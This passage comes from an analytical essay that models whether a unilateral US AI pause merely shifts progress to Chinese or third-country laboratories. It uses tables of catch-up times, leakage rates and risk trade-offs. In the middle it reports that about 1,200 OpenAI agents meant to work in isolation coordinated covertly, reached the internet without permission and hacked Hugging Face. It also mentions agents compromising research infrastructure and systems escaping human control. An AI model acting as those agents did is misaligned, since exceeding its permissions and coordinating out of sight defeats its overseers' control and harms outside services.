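| The United States; a Chinese laboratory | 8 months, full speed | 8 months | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| The United States, with tight chip controls; the same laboratory | 8 months, half speed | 16 months | 13.3 | 10.7 |
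| The United States and China; a laboratory in a third country | 18 months, 30% speed | 60 months | 50 | 40 |

The gaps for the single-company cases are realistic. In May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 160 on the Epoch index and Meta's best scored 155, a gap of about four months at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year. With gaps this small, a company that pauses alone loses its lead within months even if no one leaves, and displacement makes that happen a few weeks sooner.

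A very short pause provides little evidence about displacement. OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Even if its rivals had instantly become 20% faster, they would have made less than three days of extra progress, on top of the two weeks they gained by continuing.

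In the American case, tight chip controls add eight months. A 20% speed-up removes 1.3 months without the controls and 2.7 months with them. A supporter of a national pause who could get either chip controls or a complete ban on emigration, but not both, should choose chip controls.

The 20% figure is also higher than recruits alone would be likely to produce. In an earlier illustration, about 95 extra Chinese-born researchers returned home because of a three-year American pause. If all of them arrived on the first day and joined laboratories with 1,000 researchers between them, output would rise by a little under 5%, and the time to catch up would fall from eight months to 7.6. Know-how could shorten it further. If the newcomers also brought methods worth two months of progress, the laboratories would catch up in 5.7 months, and extra training data that made them another 5% faster would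 cut this to about 5.5.

Researchers who join organisations outside the pause can bring only methods that the leading developers have already found. Their know-how can help those organisations catch up faster, but not move past the point where the leaders stopped. Stolen model weights would take an organisation to that same point on the first day, and it could then use the model to speed up research on the next one.

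#### Longer pauses

Displacement matters most in a long pause, after outsiders have overtaken the paused developers' best models. The next table assumes the same eight-month gap at the start and shows how far the world's best model would be, at the end of an American pause, behind where it would have been without one.

| Outsiders' speed | After a one-year pause | After a three-year pause |
|---|---|---|
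| Full speed, no displacement | 8 months behind schedule | 8 months |
| Full speed, 20% faster | 5.6 months | 0.8 months |
| Half speed, no displacement | 12 months | 26 months |
| Half speed, 20% faster | 12 months | 22.4 months |

In the first row, outsiders take the lead after eight months and advance at the usual pace, so a longer pause still delays the world's best model by only eight months. In the second row, displacement eventually removes nearly all of that delay. This is the strongest quantitative case for Belrose's view, but it depends on outsiders moving at full speed beyond the frontier with nobody ahead to copy, and on a 20% gain lasting three years. The bottom two rows are far more favourable to supporters of a pause. If outsiders advance at half the usual pace, they are still short of the frozen frontier after a year, so displacement has not yet affected the best model. After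 three years, it has removed 3.6 months of a 26-month delay.

The calculation could be badly wrong if research became fully automated. Chan and colleagues find that, on one set of estimates and if no other bottleneck emerged, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Eight months of progress at the present pace would then take 24 days. If the leaders stopped just short of automating research and an outsider automated it first, the outsider could turn a small lead into a very large one before anyone renegotiated the pause.

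Whether this could happen with few chips is one of the least certain questions in the field. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce such an explosion if experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point raises it by 9%, though they think this figure has been rising.

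### Slower progress in less careful hands

A pause can slow AI and still make it more dangerous if the remaining progress happens in less safe organisations. Suppose danger grows in proportion to progress. At a leakage rate of 15%, a pause replaces 100 units of progress in participating organisations with 15 units elsewhere, so it increases the danger only if each unit elsewhere is more than 6.7 times as dangerous. This break-even ratio is one divided by the leakage rate, so it is 20 at a rate of 5% and 2 at a rate of 50%.

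It is hard to argue that the leading companies are seven times as careful as everyone else. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A Chinese laboratory might have had a worse accident or hidden a similar one, but the incident gives some support to the reader who told Christiano that Silicon Valley was already lax.

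However, danger may not grow in proportion to progress. If most of it comes from the first system capable of escaping human control, the outcome depends on who builds that system and how prepared they are. Suppose the system is twelve months beyond the present frontier, and that a careful American company would have a 5% chance of disaster and a less careful outsider 10%. Without a pause, the American company builds it in twelve months. With a long American pause, an outsider that starts eight months behind and is 20% faster builds it in 16.7 months. The pause then delays the system by less than five months. It also doubles the risk, unless the extra time produces safety methods that halve the outsider's risk and the outsider uses them.

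With tight chip controls, the same outsider needs 33 months, and the world gains 21 months. That is long enough for paused companies to develop and publish better safety methods, although a laboratory that ignored existing methods might ignore the new ones too. Researchers who moved to such a laboratory could help slightly, since some would know the safety methods and might insist on using them.

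A short pause could keep the careful American company in front. If it stopped for six months, the outsider would make 7.2 months of progress and finish less than one month behind. The careful company would then resume with almost no lead and a strong reason to cut corners. If the people who left did not return, the outsider would overtake it about four months later, other things being equal. Critics of a unilateral pause are right that it uses up a lead that careful developers might later want for safety work. Christiano thought a one-year pause in 2023 was worth much less than one later, when models would be closer to being dangerous.

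Defenders of a pause reply that rapid AI progress is dangerous whoever leads. Chan and colleagues argue that very fast progress would leave less time to prepare for biological and cyber attacks, weaken human oversight of AI research, and let whoever controlled the best systems escape the usual checks on power. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Chan's co-authors, called in September 2026 for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. On this view, delaying progress in a laxer country by even a few months has some value, because it gives governments, hospitals and software companies everywhere more time to adapt.

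Chan and colleagues note that the spread of AI to more organisations could help to preserve checks on power, since no company or state could vastly outthink the rest. Someone who mainly fears that one American company will dominate the world might therefore welcome a pause that let others catch up. People more concerned about losing control of AI would worry that more laboratories would be near the dangerous threshold, and that any of them could make the fatal mistake.

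Barnett and Scher avoid much of this trade-off by proposing that everyone halt together. They rate the risk of losing control as low under an internationally coordinated halt, and as high under either the present light regulation or an American national project to win the race. These ratings are their own judgements, and the low one assumes that the halt works. They leave how international a halt must be, and on what time scale, as a question for further research. The calculations above suggest a partial answer. With an eight-month gap, a halt of a few months could begin in one country, but a halt of several years would need either China's participation or chip controls tight enough to slow Chinese laboratories severely.
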